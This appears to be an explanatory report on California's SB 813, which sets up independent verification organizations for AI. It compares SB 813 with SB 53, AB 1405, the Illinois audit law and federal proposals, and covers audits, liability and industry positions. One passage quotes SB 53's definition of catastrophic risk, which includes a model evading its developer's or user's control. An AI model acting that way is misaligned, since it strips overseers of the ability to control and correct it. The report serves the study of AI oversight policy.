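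Suppose the developer of the driving software had paid for an audit that followed such a standard. If the pedestrian's family sued, the developer could present the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The jury would weigh it against the family's evidence, which might show that the auditor never tested the software in the conditions that led to the crash. The developer would get no automatic defense or presumption in its favor.

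The fleet owner could also cite the audit, because the clause covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it. But this would help the owner little, because an audit of the software does not excuse a company that noticed serious safety problems and sent the cars out anyway.

The audit could also help the family. The clause makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, whatever the audit's result. If the auditor had warned the developer about the fault that killed the pedestrian, the family would want the jury to know.

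The clause mainly confirms what the Consumer Attorneys of California said in 2025, that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with standards as evidence of reasonable care. It may add something in strict liability cases, where the developer's care usually doesn't matter, because it makes an audit relevant to any action over harm from AI. A court would have to decide how much an audit matters in determining whether the product was defective.

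The clause might also put pressure on companies that skip an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that voluntary audits could become "a de facto expectation." A plaintiff might argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, as its competitors did. The law rules out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but a plaintiff could still use that failure as part of a larger case. The risk is probably small until audits are common and it is clear which standards count.

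### Positions on the final bill

The last Senate floor analysis lists three supporters, Anthropic, Encode and Fathom, and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance. It does not list the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet or the Consumer Attorneys. The Assembly's analysis quotes the Chamber, but from a letter about an earlier version. Neither document shows whether these groups accepted the final text.

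Anthropic said that ordinary AI auditors examine a company's internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to test an advanced model itself and judge whether it could cause a catastrophe. The law blurs this distinction. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls, but another provision lets an IVO register without auditing legal compliance. Anthropic supported SB 813 as a first step and called for more work to require developers to have safeguards and to ensure that independent experts evaluate them.

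The Business Software Alliance considered a state framework premature while AI auditing was still developing, but the Assembly committee's staff concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring independent oversight of AI. The Alliance also thought the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent. That criticism is hard to assess yet, because the law leaves most of the detail to criteria that GovOps has until 2028 to write.

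Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. OpenAI endorsed California's approach in a blog post that day, CIO Dive reported, though it would have preferred a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the outlet that she expected the laws to be the first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. The commission was supposed to write those expectations, but under the final law they will depend on what the working groups identify and what each IVO proposes.

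The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. If GovOps takes all the time the law allows and designates the first IVO as soon as its criteria are ready, the Legislature will not receive an IVO's first annual report until 2029.

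## How does SB 813 relate to SB 53 and to laws that require AI audits?

California began regulating the largest AI developers a year before SB 813 became law. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed Senator Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires those developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, but it does not require them to let an outsider check that they do.

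### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers," whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 probably would not cover the driving software in the pedestrian's case.

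A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

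The law also contains rules on incidents, whistleblowers and penalties:

- Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- They may not silence or punish employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.
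- The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

SB 53 regulates the use of outside evaluators only by requiring disclosure. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could probably satisfy both provisions by stating that it used none. But if it promises outside testing in its framework and then skips the tests, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable, at least until the developer revises its framework.

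According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's July 2025 draft would have required a developer to publish when it gave outsiders access to a model before release, how much access they had, and whether they were independent. The developer would also have had to disclose any limits it had placed on what they could tell the public or the government. Under the enacted law, readers may learn that an evaluator took part but none of these details.

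### How SB 53 lost its audit requirement

In May 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its suspense file but held SB 813 there. The Senate then passed SB 53 by 37 to 0. At that stage SB 53 was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it that summer to carry out the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

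The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. The report's recommendations included third-party assessment, and in July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require it. Starting in 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the Attorney General would have received the results.

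In late August, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still listed the audit requirement as section 22757.14 in its outline of SB 53. In the enacted law, that section instead tells the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis of SB 813 mentions the removal of the audit clause but does not identify who wanted it. It also lists bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care AI that also lost audit clauses.

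An auditor would have checked only whether a developer followed its own protocol, so a developer with a weak protocol could have passed the audit.

When Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the expert group. The clause removed from SB 53 came closer to codifying that recommendation, because it would have required assessments. SB 813 only helps companies that want an assessment find a qualified assessor.

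### What the two laws leave undone

| | SB 53 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Bodies that apply to become IVOs, which may assess any kind of AI system |
| What is compulsory | Developers must publish safety information and report incidents, and large ones must follow their own frameworks | GovOps must prepare the designation process, and IVOs must report annually. Developers have no duties |
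| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and the Attorney General enforces the law | GovOps checks IVOs, which check AI systems if a company hires them |
| What follows for liability | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Injured people's existing rights to sue do not change | No penalties for developers. An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |

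Suppose a large developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue if the developer skips the tests, but the Attorney General first has to find out, perhaps from a whistleblower. Once GovOps has designated IVOs, the developer could hire one to judge whether the tests were rigorous and the model was safe to release, but neither law requires this. SB 813 also gives an IVO no right to see a model or a company's records, so the developer would decide how much to show.

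Anthropic has proposed rules that would close much of this gap. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but said nobody yet knew how to design it. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules. Its proposal, which the committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes, would require developers of advanced AI to regularly hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, and would publish a review stating where it disagreed with the developer.

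### Registered auditors and IVOs

AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, regulates AI auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires GovOps to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

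To register, an auditor mainly has to tell GovOps which California laws it audits under, what accreditations it holds, and what standards and procedures it uses. The law requires auditors to staff each audit with competent people, but it does not direct GovOps to test their competence before registering an auditor.

AB 1405's rules on conduct are more demanding. A registered auditor may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, was materially involved in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. In its report, the auditor must list deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and describe anything it could not examine. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

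Before the bill passed, Bauer-Kahan weakened its limits on auditors going to work for their clients. An earlier version made auditors wait a year after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

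Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. GovOps may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

A registered auditor could check that the developer that promised to test for biological weapons had run those tests, since SB 53 makes following a developer's own framework a legal duty. An IVO could judge whether the tests were able to detect the danger. Anyone selling compliance audits must register, while designation as an IVO is optional and depends on expertise in assessing risk. An IVO that also sells compliance audits will have to register from 2029.

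SB 813's definitions do not fit this division of labor. The enacted text defines an IVO as a kind of compliance auditor, but under a later clause an IVO need not audit compliance "in order to register with the agency." For example, a laboratory that only tests whether models can help make weapons could not become an IVO because it does not meet the definition of an AI auditor, even though its lack of compliance work should not matter under the later clause.

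The word "register" is probably left over from an earlier version of SB 813, which referred to "registered" IVOs. McNerney changed this to "designated" elsewhere in the bill. If "register" here means "be designated," GovOps has a good reason to accept the laboratory, because the clause would otherwise have no effect. The word could also refer to AB 1405's registry, but then the clause would add little, since AB 1405 defines an AI auditor more broadly, as anyone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. The Legislature could remove the conflict by using that definition in SB 813.

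SB 813's clause on lawsuits refers to an "audit," so lawyers might also argue in court over whether a test of a model's dangerous capabilities counts as one.

### Laws and bills that require an outside check

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's rules for large frontier developers, but it also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that was dropped from SB 53. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that Illinois enacted the bill in July 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was the first such law in the country.

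The California committee's staff described the audits in the Illinois bill while it was awaiting the governor's signature. Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. These are mainly compliance audits, so they should detect whether a developer ignores its framework but may not detect that the framework is too weak.

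Other states have considered independent verification but have not gone as far as Illinois. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot program. MLex reported in September 2026 that Connecticut and Virginia had set up working groups and pilots on auditing and verification. Ohio's HB 628 was still a proposal when TechNet cited it in the summer of 2026.

The most ambitious plan is a federal one, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would make every large frontier developer hire an IVO licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to an explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The IVO would judge whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable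 level. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to staff. The draft thus adopts SB 813's idea of officially recognized experts but would require developers to use them, which California's law does not.

The draft has not become law. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As introduced, the bill applied ongoing assessment by licensed IVOs only to "very large frontier developers," according to BillTrack50's summary. It would also have overridden state laws that imposed new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports. SB 813 would have been less likely to be overridden than Illinois's law, because SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers. In September, MLex reported that the FRONTIER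 Act had not advanced.

### Would state rules conflict?

TechNet feared that a California scheme would add to a patchwork of state rules, some of them technically incompatible, and that companies would spend more on compliance without making their systems clearly safer. It also saw a risk of conflict within California, where two bills on companion chatbots had their own audit rules.

This argument was stronger against the June version of SB 813, under which a state commission would have written two tiers of standards. The final law creates no California safety standard for AI systems, and a developer can decline to hire an IVO whose methods conflict with another state's rules. GovOps must also try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits and reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements. Conflicts could become costly if California later required assessments, or if courts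 began to expect them.

The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about the final law, telling MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of adding to the fragmentation. OpenAI viewed the law more favorably. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that without federal action, "California can help establish the rules of the road" for a national system. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, also expected other states to follow California's lead.

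If a few respected IVOs worked for all the large developers, they would have a commercial reason to use the same methods everywhere, and voluntary standards could spread without any state imposing them on the others. Illinois's annual audits might also bring these IVOs steady business. But SB 813 cannot make another state accept an IVO's work, and its criteria for choosing IVOs may differ from those that Congress or other states adopt.
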